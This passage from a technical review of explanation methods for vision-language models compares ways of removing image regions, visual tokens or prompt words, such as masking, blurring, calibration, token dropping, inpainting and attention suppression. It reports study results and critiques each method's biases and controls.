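where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. With $m$ classes this adds $m^2+m$ numbers, or six for a yes-or-no answer. To find them, the analyst runs the model on pairs of complete and masked inputs and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected output on the masked input matches, as closely as possible, the label the model gave to the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which the search could get stuck. Since the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate $W$ and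 $b$ for each masking rate.

The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of text and three of tables. On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the measured bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the gaps with the average color reduced it only to 0.097. On the brain scans, however, retraining the whole model on masked images worked better than MCal, reducing the bias to 0.0007. MCal needs separate corrections for different masking rates, since a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall. With MCal, the regions of the brain scans that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence when shown alone, and in selected examples LIME assigned less importance to the borders of the scan.

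None of the eight datasets combines images with text. MCal could be applied to a VLM that answers yes or no, if the analyst can read its logits. But a VLM that generates free text chooses each token from tens of thousands, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction may overfit with that many classes.

### Whether the corrected model has the same reasons

An explanation made with MCal describes the original model plus the added layer. How far it can depart from the original explanation is easy to work out for Shapley values calculated on the logits. Let $\phi_i(j)$ be the score that patch $i$ gets for class $j$ in the original model. The formula always subtracts one output from another, so the constants in $b$ cancel, and with a single correction the new score for class $c$ is

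$$\phi_i^{\text{MCal}}(c)=\sum_j W_{cj}\,\phi_i(j)$$

The corrected explanation is a weighted mixture of the original explanations for all the classes. If the correction consists only of constants, the scores do not change. In the two-class example, a constant that favors "tumor" could bring the shares back to 50 and 50 and the measured bias to zero, while every patch kept its original score. Separate constants for each masking rate do not cancel, but they depend only on how many patches are missing, so they add the same amount to every patch's score. Only $W$ can therefore change the ranking on the logit scale. Scores calculated on probabilities can change with either kind of constant, because a given shift in the logits has a larger effect near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

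This usefully restricts MCal to reweighting what the original model already computed from the masked image, so it cannot find a tumor that did not affect the logits. If a model's tendency to predict "healthy" depends little on which patches are missing, subtracting it should bring the scores closer to those the analyst wanted.

The training target is harder to defend. Every masked scan is given the label of the complete scan, even when the black patches cover the tumor. MCal therefore learns, as far as the logits allow, to predict "tumor" even when the tumor is hidden. But an analyst who covers a tumor wants to see whether the prediction changes. Sridhar and colleagues report, as an improvement, that the corrected model's output falls less when they remove the highest-ranked regions. A smaller drop is useful in a model that must work with incomplete scans, but in an explanation it may mean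 that the correction has hidden a real dependence on those regions.

Sridhar and colleagues describe the corrected classifier as a new model to deploy in place of the old one, and the corrected map is the right explanation for that model. For an answer the original model has already given, the corrected map is better treated as a second estimate alongside the uncorrected one. If both maps rank the same regions highest, the drift did not decide the result. If they differ, the explanation depends on the correction, and its author should say so.

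### Blurring, retraining and leaving samples out

A blurred patch has no sharp border and keeps the colors of the photograph, so it looks less out of place than a black one. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the ResNet's missingness bias without eliminating it. Blur also leaves information behind, and they could still roughly guess the class of completely blurred photographs. A region that scores zero under blur may be irrelevant to the prediction, or the model may still be able to recognize it.

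Retraining can instead make blanked images familiar to the model. When Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet on images with half the squares missing, black squares no longer disrupted its labels, and its LIME maps became clearly better than random ones. But as with retraining on masked text, the result is a different model. Training also took about twenty hours on four graphics processors for a network of 26 million parameters, and the VLMs in this literature have billions. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a ResNet trained on images with gray patches handled gray well but still drew information from the shape of the covered area.

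Another approach is to keep strange altered images but give them less weight. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) does this by estimating how closely each altered image resembles the original data. The method works with RISE, occlusion and LIME, and it improved their results in most of its experiments, especially for RISE. It suits methods that average over many masks, because reliable samples can then count for more than unreliable ones. Occlusion computes each score from a single altered image, so a low weight can shrink a doubtful score but cannot replace it with a better one. The weights can also favor images with little covered, since those look most normal, but such images show the least about regions that matter only in combination.

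### Layer masking

Layer masking, a method by Balasubramanian and Feizi, makes a convolutional network ignore a region of an image without retraining the network. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter runs, the software empties the masked area and fills a narrow strip along its border with averages of the neighboring visible values to avoid a sharp edge. It then updates the mask to fit the filter's output and repeats these steps at the next layer. Near the end, where the network would normally average over the whole image, it averages over only the visible part.

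The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on images masked in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, averaged over all amounts of masking, from none of the image to all of it.

| Removal | Random squares first | Most important squares first | Least important squares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Gray | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Removing the most important squares first should cause more errors than removing random ones. With black and gray fills, random removal caused more errors, because the important squares lie close together and merge into one large patch, while random squares form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the important squares first did cause more errors. This is strong evidence that the pattern of squares, more than the missing content, caused most of the errors with black and gray fills.

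LIME maps made with layer masking also matched the outlines of the labelled objects better than maps made with black or gray masking. This match partly reflects how plausible the maps look, since a network may have relied on the background. Layer masking has a more basic limitation for VLMs because it works on convolutional layers, and VLM encoders mostly have few or none.

### Dropping tokens in a VLM

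Token dropping is the natural equivalent of blanking for transformers. In the classifiers that Jain and colleagues studied, the software converts each patch into a token, adds information about its position, and deletes the unwanted tokens before the first self-attention layer, so no other token draws on them. In their test on photographs of people from an object-recognition dataset, deleting the people this way disturbed the transformer's labels for other objects less than blacking them out disturbed the ResNet's.

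*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and treats token dropping as free of missingness bias, which the evidence doesn't fully support. Sridhar and colleagues tested a transformer modified to ignore masked patches, as Jain and colleagues had suggested. On the image dataset where MCal lowered the measured bias from 0.170 to 0.009, this modification lowered it only to 0.150. Some of the remaining bias may be due to lost information, which the formula counts as bias, but a model can still respond oddly to a partial image even when nothing fills the gaps.

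VLMs add a difficulty because an image passes through two stacks of self-attention layers, one in the visual encoder and one in the language model. Visual tokens are easiest to delete between the two, where they form a simple list, but by then each token has drawn on all the others. The token for a patch of grass next to a dog may still carry the information that there is a dog after the dog's own tokens are deleted.

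Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, give an idea of how much information about an object remains after its tokens are blanked. After the encoder had finished, they replaced all the tokens covering an object with an average visual token and asked three VLMs to list the objects in the image. To rule out guesses based on the rest of the scene, they chose photographs in which the models did not list the object after an editing program had painted it out.

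| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 65% | 83% |
| Object | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbors | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Object and two rings | 11% | 13% | 21% |

The percentages show how often each model still named the object. Replacing the same number of random tokens changed almost nothing, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. That is fair for most of the information, but the models still named the object in a fifth to a third of cases after its tokens were removed. Removing the nearest neighboring tokens as well lowered that share further, as one would expect if the encoder had spread some of the content outward. Imprecise outlines could also contribute. An analyst who removed a dog's tokens and still got the answer "dog" could wrongly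 conclude that the model had guessed.

Random deletion is open to the same doubt. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that two VLMs lost only about 3% of their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects when three-quarters of the visual tokens were deleted. They note that the encoder may already have mixed information between the patches.

The remedy is to delete patches before they reach the encoder. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2-VL, deleting blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, the area that one token covers when it reaches the language model. The models still often reported the deleted object. No visual content from inside the blocks could have reached the other tokens, so the rest of the scene or the wording of the question probably prompted the answer. However, blocks this large can't follow an object's outline exactly,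 so deleting them also removes some background or leaves part of the object.

In models such as Qwen2.5-VL, each visual token has coordinates that give the language model its position in the image. If the software renumbers the remaining tokens after a deletion, those beyond the gap move, so the analyst has rearranged the image as well as removed part of it. *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026) therefore keeps the remaining tokens' original coordinates.

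Instead of deleting tokens, one can leave them all in place and block the language model's attention to some of them. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared this with five kinds of replacement on Qwen3-VL-4B. They used each method to remove all the visual tokens while keeping the question, then measured how far the model's answer was from its answer to the question alone, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also used each method to calculate a Shapley-based score of how strongly the language prior drove each answer. A positive score means that the text prevailed in pulling the model toward the answer it would give without the image.

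| Removal | Distance from the text-only answer | Average score on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | +0.181 |
| Average token | 1.38 | −0.154 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | +0.034 |
| Black | 2.72 | −0.148 |
| Blur | 3.14 | +0.138 |
| Gray | 3.27 | −0.030 |

Blocking attention came closest to a real absence of the image. Some of blur's distance from it is expected, because a blurred photograph still shows something. All six removal methods ranked the 100 test questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with blocked attention, and wrong answers always scored higher than right ones by a similar margin. But the average score on wrong answers was positive for three methods and negative for the other three. An analyst could use any of the six to find the answers most affected by the language prior, but the claim that the prior outweighed the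 image in the model's errors would hold with blocked attention and fail with black pixels.

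## Replacing or erasing objects with image editing

An analyst can have an image generator repaint the part of a photograph that contains a tennis racket to show an empty hand, or a hand holding an umbrella, instead of covering the racket with black pixels. Repainting a region to match its surroundings is called inpainting, and replacing one object with another is called an object swap. The result looks like an ordinary photograph, so missingness bias should have less influence on the VLM's answer. However, the explanation now also depends on the image generator, and the VLM responds to whatever the generator painted, including changes the analyst didn't request.

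### From gray patches to plausible backgrounds

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) showed that the effect of removing part of an image can depend heavily on what replaces it. For one photograph, an image classifier gave the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a gray square covered part of the car, but to 0.003 when gray patches covered the background and left the car visible. With inpainting instead of gray, the probability fell steeply only when the whole car disappeared.

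In a larger test, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. The classifier recognized 92.3% of the birds in the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after graying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. They conclude that inpainting removes evidence of the bird better than blur or gray. But noise reduced recognition the most, perhaps because it also disrupts the classifier, so low recognition alone doesn't show that a filling is good.

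Inpainting is not always more natural than a flat color. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compared altered and real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a classifier's internal features have similar distributions in the two sets. LIME's usual flat colors scored 30.5, DeepFill (the inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used) scored 56.5, and LaMa, a newer inpainter, scored 6.7. With LaMa, the regions LIME highlighted were somewhat better at producing the label when shown alone. But repeated explanations of the same image were slightly less consistent than with flat colors, and each took almost three times as long. Lindl and colleagues suspect that consistency fell because the way LaMa fills one region depends on which other regions are missing.

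### Locating, editing and asking again

For a yes-or-no question about an object, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the object. A language model takes its name from the question, and an object detector draws a box around it.
2. Segment the object, which means marking exactly the pixels that belong to it.
3. Erase or swap the object, and leave the rest of the photograph alone.
4. Confirm that the object is gone and that nothing else has changed.
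5. Ask the VLM the same question about the edited photograph, and compare the probabilities as well as the answers.

Lan and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract the object's name, Grounding DINO to detect the object, SAM 2 to segment it and Gemini 3 to replace it with something unrelated. They kept only photographs with a single, clearly identifiable target, because a second object of the same kind would make "yes" the right answer even after the edit. They also checked the replacements by hand. Of 149 questions whose true answer was "yes", 117 remained. The results therefore come from photographs that are easy to edit. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) narrows the selection further, to objects that cover between 1.5% and 20% of the image, barely overlap others and lie away from the border.

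### When the object is gone and the answer is still yes

Lan and colleagues first deleted visual tokens at random, which barely lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B even did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing. Since the tokens might have exchanged information before they were deleted, Lan and colleagues next damaged the photographs themselves. They used questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 96% correctly with the original photographs, 87% with the top half black and 81% with the bottom-left quarter black as well. Mixing in random noise lowered its accuracy to 89% when the noise made up half of the image and to 60% when it made up three-quarters. With an entirely black picture, which Lan and colleagues label "no image", accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

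They take the small losses as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model depends on fine visual detail. Overall accuracy also understates the damage, because half the questions have the true answer "no", and black areas rarely make a model report an absent object. When the test also allowed the answer "unknown", blacking out three-quarters of the image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 97% to 77%. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 58% on questions whose true answer was "yes", but only from 99% to 96% on those whose true answer was "no". Some objects must also have remained visible in the uncovered quarter. The models rarely chose "unknown", though when noise covered three-quarters of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B did so 81% of the time and Gemma 78%.

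Lan and colleagues then altered only the object named in the question, because damaging the whole image cannot show which part of it mattered. They blacked out only the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or replaced it. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on POPE questions whose correct answer for the original photograph was "yes".

| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Object's box black | Object swapped |
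|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Lan and colleagues suggest that when an object's pixels are blacked out, the surrounding scene may be enough for the model to keep answering "yes". The silhouette may also help explain the answer, since a glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove. Blacking out the whole box around the object removes the silhouette but also hides some of the surroundings. It also leaves open what is behind the box, and a person might guess a glove too.

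A swap leaves the surroundings visible and shows what is now in the object's place. Qwen3-VL-32B fell to 0.35 after the swap, from 0.90 or 0.74 when the object was blacked out. If the surroundings alone had produced those higher scores, the score should have stayed nearly as high after the swap. Most of the model's "yes" answers about blacked-out objects therefore probably depended on the outline or on uncertainty about what was hidden. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell only from 0.71 with a black box to 0.63 with a swap, so the surroundings are a more likely explanation for its answers, unless it failed to recognize the new object.

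The answers also conceal changes in the probabilities behind them. Lan and colleagues calculated the margin

$$\Delta=\ln p(\text{yes})-\ln p(\text{no})$$

which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. Its mean was 4.56 for the original photographs, 2.20 with the object's pixels black, 1.14 with its box black, 1.05 after a swap and −0.14 for a black picture. Blacking out the object's pixels therefore removed about half of the support for "yes" that a wholly black picture removed, (4.56 − 2.20)/(4.56 + 0.14), though most answers did not change. An explanation based only on answers would give those pixels almost no credit.

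Lan and colleagues also asked the models to list the objects in each picture and ranked every possible first token by its probability. The target object's median rank was 85 in the original photographs and 458 after the swap. A list can start with any object in the picture, or with a number, so a low rank for one object is not surprising, though they take the rank of 85 as a sign that the object is only weakly represented even when visible. They suggest the visual encoder as a possible cause of the models' insensitivity to detail, because tokens from different parts of the image become more alike in its deeper layers.

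### Separating the outline from the object

To control for silhouettes, Balasubramanian and Feizi painted over an object in its exact shape and measured how often a ResNet still gave the right label. Then they cut the mask into four quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which kept its area and color but destroyed its shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines, the network lost much less accuracy with the intact shape, relative to the broken one, when the mask was painted black or gray than when layer masking was used. Layer masking hides the outline too, so the network had probably been using the outline to recognize the painted-over objects.

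Moving the quarters also uncovers parts of the object, which makes it easier to recognize, so the comparison can underestimate the effect of the outline. When a pizza fills the picture, the comparison mostly measures how much of the pizza is uncovered. An analyst working with a VLM can instead cover the object with several different shapes, each large enough to hide it, and check whether the answer depends on the shape.

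### Editing what the model cites as its reasons

A VLM's own explanation can also determine what to edit. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, ask a VLM a question about a picture and then ask which visual features led to its answer. A second language model extracts the features from this explanation and writes an editing instruction for each. In one example from their prompts, a VLM identifies a man as a doctor and cites his white coat and stethoscope, so the instruction is to replace the stethoscope with red headphones. An image editor makes the change, and the VLM answers and explains again.

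A language model then judges the result. For each feature $i$, the prediction change score $\text{PCS}_i$ is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit and 0 if not. The concept consistency score $\text{NCC}_i$ is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit and 0 if not. For an explanation with $k$ features, the overall score is

$$\text{CCS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{PCS}_i\cdot\text{NCC}_i$$

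so a feature counts only if the VLM passes both tests. Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.559, InternVL3-14B 0.556, Pixtral-12B 0.504 and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B 0.435.

Changing the image editor from FLUX.1 Kontext to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, which moved by no more than 0.03. But using Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the features and judge the results lowered the score from 0.674 to 0.555. That drop is as large as Gemini's lead over Qwen2.5-VL, so the ranking of models may depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues recommend the more powerful judge, but here it belongs to the same family as the model with the highest score.

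The score is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. If the white coat is enough to identify a doctor, the answer will stay the same without the stethoscope, and the judge may count this against a correct explanation. The judge receives the editing instruction but not the edited picture, so if the editor leaves the stethoscope in place, a VLM that correctly reports it can lose the point. A VLM that describes pictures well will also mention the headphones regardless of what led to its first answer, so a higher score may partly reflect better image recognition.

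### How edits mislead

An inpainter fills a hole with whatever is likely to be there, so it has the same problem as conditional removal. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that it may paint a masked snout back onto a dog. Leftover pixels make this more likely. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, but the mask missed their edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from the remaining fragments. Widening the mask solved the problem. But a wider mask also covers more of the neighboring content, and in their tests, widening it by three pixels gave better explanations on average than widening it by eight.

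Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, also often replace an object or insert new content when the task is to remove it, according to *CLIPAway* (2024). In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that finds harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. When Stable Diffusion replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found no seals in 36 of 44 photographs. When they tried to turn the seals into boats, the generator failed to add a boat in 24 of the 44 photographs. The detector identified half of the 20 plausible boats as seals.

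Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. But Stable Diffusion had painted each boat inside the outline of a seal, so the outline's shape may partly explain the confusion. They report that detections disappeared in 59% of attempted boat swaps overall, but this figure includes the 24 photographs without a boat, so it is weak evidence of how the detector responds to boats.

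An edit that removes an object can still leave traces of it. *BEAF* (2024), which tests whether VLMs change their answers when objects are removed, uses 1,727 edited versions of 500 photographs. The automatic edits often left shadows, afterimages or fragments such as a cat's tail, from which people and models could infer the missing object, so human annotators corrected the images. Without that correction, a model might answer "yes" to "Is there a cat?" because of the tail, and an analyst could wrongly attribute the answer to a language prior.

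Image editing can alter parts of the picture that the analyst wanted to keep. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* limits this by cutting out a square around the object, inpainting only that crop and pasting it back, so everything outside the square stays the same. Sometimes the problem is that the instruction combines several changes. One example in the prompts of Ding and colleagues turns a male firefighter into a woman and the fire hose into a cello. If the model's answer changes, nobody can tell which edit caused it.

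A realistic edit can still produce an unusual scene. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues pasted intact seals into 15 new settings, including an office and a city. Detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 composites, which suggests that the detector depends little on the background. In some settings, however, the detector labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals. These errors show how it handles unusual images and may be irrelevant to the original detection.

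### Controls for edits

The most useful control is to remove an irrelevant object of about the same size. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) did this on a large scale with three question-answering models older than current VLMs. They removed objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, and the models changed 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of their answers. Three people reviewed 4,960 of the questions where an edit had changed an answer, and all three agreed in 91% of cases that the original answer was still right. Visible mistakes in the edits therefore explain only a small part of the changes.

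Agarwal and colleagues attribute the changes to false associations that the models had learned. They note that the weakest model went from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.9% of cases, while a random choice among its 3,000 possible answers would do so in about 0.013%. But a model usually gives similar scores to a few plausible answers, so even a slight disturbance can change which one it picks. The 6.9% may therefore include many cases in which the removed object did not influence the answer.

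Analysts can erase an irrelevant object to estimate how much the editing itself changes a model's answer. Suppose that, when a model is asked whether someone is playing tennis, erasing a racket lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.40 and erasing an equally large water bottle lowers it by 0.15 (invented numbers). Then only about 0.25 of the drop is specific to the racket. The subtraction is approximate because the two edits can disturb the picture differently. The control object must also be irrelevant to the question. A tennis ball would be a bad choice because it is evidence that someone is playing tennis.

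Another control is to run the editor without asking for any change in content. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, masked the center of photographs, had Stable Diffusion reconstruct it and compared the captions that VLMs wrote before and after. Some captions changed a man to a woman or a plane to a truck, though the reconstructions looked plausible. In a separate vision encoder, attention shifted most within the repainted area, and more in later layers than in early ones. This is a severe version of the control, because the inpainter has to generate hidden content, such as a face, without the original pixels. Repainting a patch of plain wall or grass is a better test of the traces the editor itself leaves.

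The analyst should also repeat each edit with several image editors and random seeds. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues found that two similar-looking replacements gave opposite results, with no detection in one and a detection with 0.45 confidence in the other. Their detection threshold was 0.40, so the underlying scores could have been close. Reporting the scores alongside the yes-or-no results would show how large the difference was.

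Software can do part of the checking. *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) uses one object detector to confirm that the removed object is gone and another to check that the remaining objects are still in place. *ERASCORE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of the same name that compares each repainted patch with the untouched parts of the original scene. It also checks for new objects in front of the surface that should continue behind the removed one. This second check helps when an inpainter copies an object from elsewhere in the scene, since each patch of the copy can look right. On 808 images, ERASCORE's rankings of removals correlated at 0.67 with human participants' rankings, higher than any of the 29 alternatives. It isn't suitable for object swaps, where the new object is supposed to differ from the scene.

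That level of agreement is too low to replace human review. Reviewers should compare the original and edited images side by side and record whether the object is gone, whether anything else has changed, and the correct answer to the question for the edited image. They should do this before seeing the VLM's new answer, so that it cannot influence which edits they reject. Reviewers may still miss traces that a model can detect, so the analyst also needs the control edits.

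## Masking words in a prompt

Removing a word from a question can disrupt its grammar, turning it into a different question or something that is no longer a question, whereas a photograph with a racket painted out is still a photograph. Words are easier to isolate than objects, though, because text already comes in separate pieces and nobody has to trace an outline.

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate and the prompt "Is the cup left of the plate?", and answers "yes". An analyst who wants to know how much the answer depended on "left of" can change the prompt in several ways.

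| Method | What the VLM receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Is the cup the plate?" | The prompt is shorter, and the question is about identity |
| Mask token or made-up string | "Is the cup xxxx the plate?" | The VLM has to process a placeholder it may never have seen in a question |
| Neutral substitute | "Is the cup near the plate?" | The question is about distance |
| Paraphrase | "Is the plate right of the cup?" | The wording changes but the meaning stays |
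| Attention suppression | The original question | The VLM's internal calculation changes |

Deleting the words changes the right answer to "no", so the probability of "yes" should fall steeply. If "near" replaces them instead, the right answer is probably still "yes", and the probability may not change. Deletion would then give "left of" a high score and substitution a score close to zero, even if the VLM interpreted every version of the question correctly.

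Deletion also shifts the words after the gap to earlier positions, and language models use the position of each token. Replacing a two-token phrase with a single placeholder shifts them too, but by less. The paraphrase changes the words but keeps their meaning, so it can't measure the value of the information. It is useful as a control because any change in the answer must come from the wording.

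### Mask tokens and made-up strings

Some models learn a mask token during training. LXMERT, a VLM from 2019, learned partly by predicting hidden words in sentences about images, as the language model BERT had done with text alone. In such a model, the mask token marks the place of a missing word. Most of today's generative VLMs learned by predicting the next token instead. That training doesn't hide words in the middle of a sentence, so these models have no token with this meaning, and an analyst has to use one that the model learned for another purpose or hardly learned at all.

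*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses a mask token, chosen separately for each language model. It replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with the mask and describes this as a clean baseline without out-of-distribution artifacts, which is hard to accept for a model that never learned what the token stands for.

Diffusion language models are an exception because they start with a row of mask tokens and gradually replace them with words, so masks are normal input for them. But a mask marks a position for the model to fill, so masking a word is not the same as indicating that nothing is there. *Elastic-dLLM* (2026) found that the internal features of mask tokens form a cluster clearly separate from those of finished words.

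If a made-up string such as "xxxx" replaces a word, a current model may treat it as a typing error, a censored word or a blank to fill in. Older models replaced every word outside their vocabulary with one unknown-word token, which appeared regularly in their training data. Current tokenizers split any string into familiar fragments, so the model receives "xxxx" as ordinary text.

### Comparing the replacements

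Hase and colleagues argue that a model's response to an unfamiliar placeholder depends partly on its random initialization. Two copies of a model trained from different initializations could therefore agree on every ordinary prompt, yet masking could produce different rankings of the words in a prompt.

To find out which replacements are least disruptive, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Since every method removed the same tokens, they attribute differences in accuracy to how much the resulting inputs differed from the model's training data.

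The two methods that did the least damage were blocking all attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. Setting the tokens' vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses and combining the predictions was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

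That last result is odd, because a language model's predictions should produce the most natural text. A likely reason is that they also add false information. If "terrible" fills the gap in "The film was ___", the sentence reads normally but no longer fits a positive review, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the text is. BERT and RoBERTa were both trained to fill in masks, so the mask token's good result doesn't carry over to generative VLMs. Blocking attention is safer for these models, but it requires access to their internals.

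Hase and colleagues trained models on masked inputs by adding a copy of every example that kept 5% to 50% of its tokens and its original label. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between the replacements, so that even plain deletion became acceptable. They do not claim that it eliminates the influence of random initialization. Because the label stays the same, the model also learns to guess the original answer from a few leftover words, even when the decisive word is gone, which could make that word look less important than it was.

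### Turning down attention to a word

AtMan is a milder form of blocked attention, which Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, apply to both text and image tokens. In each attention layer, a token computes a score for every token it can draw on, and a function called softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. To suppress token $i$, AtMan multiplies every score $h_{ji}$ that another token $j$ gives it by a small factor, in all layers at once:

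$$\tilde{h}_{ji}=(1-f)\,h_{ji},\qquad f=0.9$$

The software then measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls and repeats this for each token. When a model continued "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect.

AtMan alters attention scores and leaves the content of each token unchanged, so the prompt keeps its grammar, length and word order. Deiseroth and colleagues say that this avoids the distribution shift of methods that obscure the input. However, the model was not trained with altered attention scores, so its internal state may still be unusual.

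Multiplying a score by 0.1 also doesn't always reduce attention. Suppose a token can draw on only two others, one of which has a score of 0. If the suppressed token's score is 2, its share of attention falls from 88% to 55%. If its score is −2, multiplying raises it to −0.2, and its share rises from 12% to 45%. Deiseroth and colleagues point out that a token with a score of zero still receives attention, and they tried subtracting from the scores instead. This worked slightly better for single tokens but slightly worse for groups of similar tokens, which AtMan normally suppresses together in images because an object such as a panda covers many tokens, and the model can still identify it if only one is suppressed.

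In tests of how well the highlighted areas matched human outlines of objects, partially suppressing tokens worked better than masking them completely. But that match is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, a documentation page for a product that uses AtMan, gives examples of such scores for text. For the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is" and the answer "cheese", "French" gets the highest score, 1.214. When the prompt includes "I am French and a programmer", the answer becomes "pizza" and "French" gets −1.025, because suppressing it makes "pizza" more likely.

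Another example on the page is less convincing. A user supplies a passage about the founding of Rome, asks which country Rome is in, and tells the model to answer from the passage. The model answers "Italy", and the passage gets a score of −0.181, which Aleph Alpha takes as a sign that the answer is a hallucination. But the answer is correct, and the score means only that suppressing the passage did not make it less likely. Even a passage that mentioned Italy could get a score near zero if the model already knew the answer.

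### Prompts reduced to nonsense

Models can remain confident in an answer when little of the question is left. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a prompt as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One of their three models answered questions about photographs. When they cut "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", the model still answered "yellow", and its confidence fell from 0.827 to 0.819.

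The questions about photographs shrank to 2.3 words on average, and the model's confidence even rose slightly. By design, the model's answers stayed the same, but people given the same photographs answered 76% of the full questions correctly and only 41% of the reduced ones. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because training rewarded the models for confident answers and never trained them to lower their confidence when a question was incomplete.

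An explanation that gives "color" a low score in such a case is accurate in that the model did not need the word. But the model may have learned that questions about flowers are usually about color, so the low score does not show that the model worked out from the photograph that the user wanted a color.

Removing one word can also abruptly change how the others rank. In a text-only example, Feng and colleagues removed the word that the method had rated least important in a question, and "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important. Its contribution depended heavily on the presence of the other word, although a heatmap suggests that each word contributes separately.

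Feng and colleagues tried to correct the models by training them to be uncertain about reduced prompts. For the model that answered questions about photographs, the shortest questions that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 2.9 words on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The improvement was small, and many of the reduced questions must still have been meaningless.

### Three ways to score a generated answer

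That model chose its answer from a fixed list, but a generative VLM given only "flower?" may describe the flower or ask what the user wants to know. The analyst then has to convert this response into a number.

One option is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is after the altered prompt. For an original answer of $m$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and an altered prompt $x'$, the average log-probability is

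$$s(x')=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ln p(a_k\mid \text{image},x',a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

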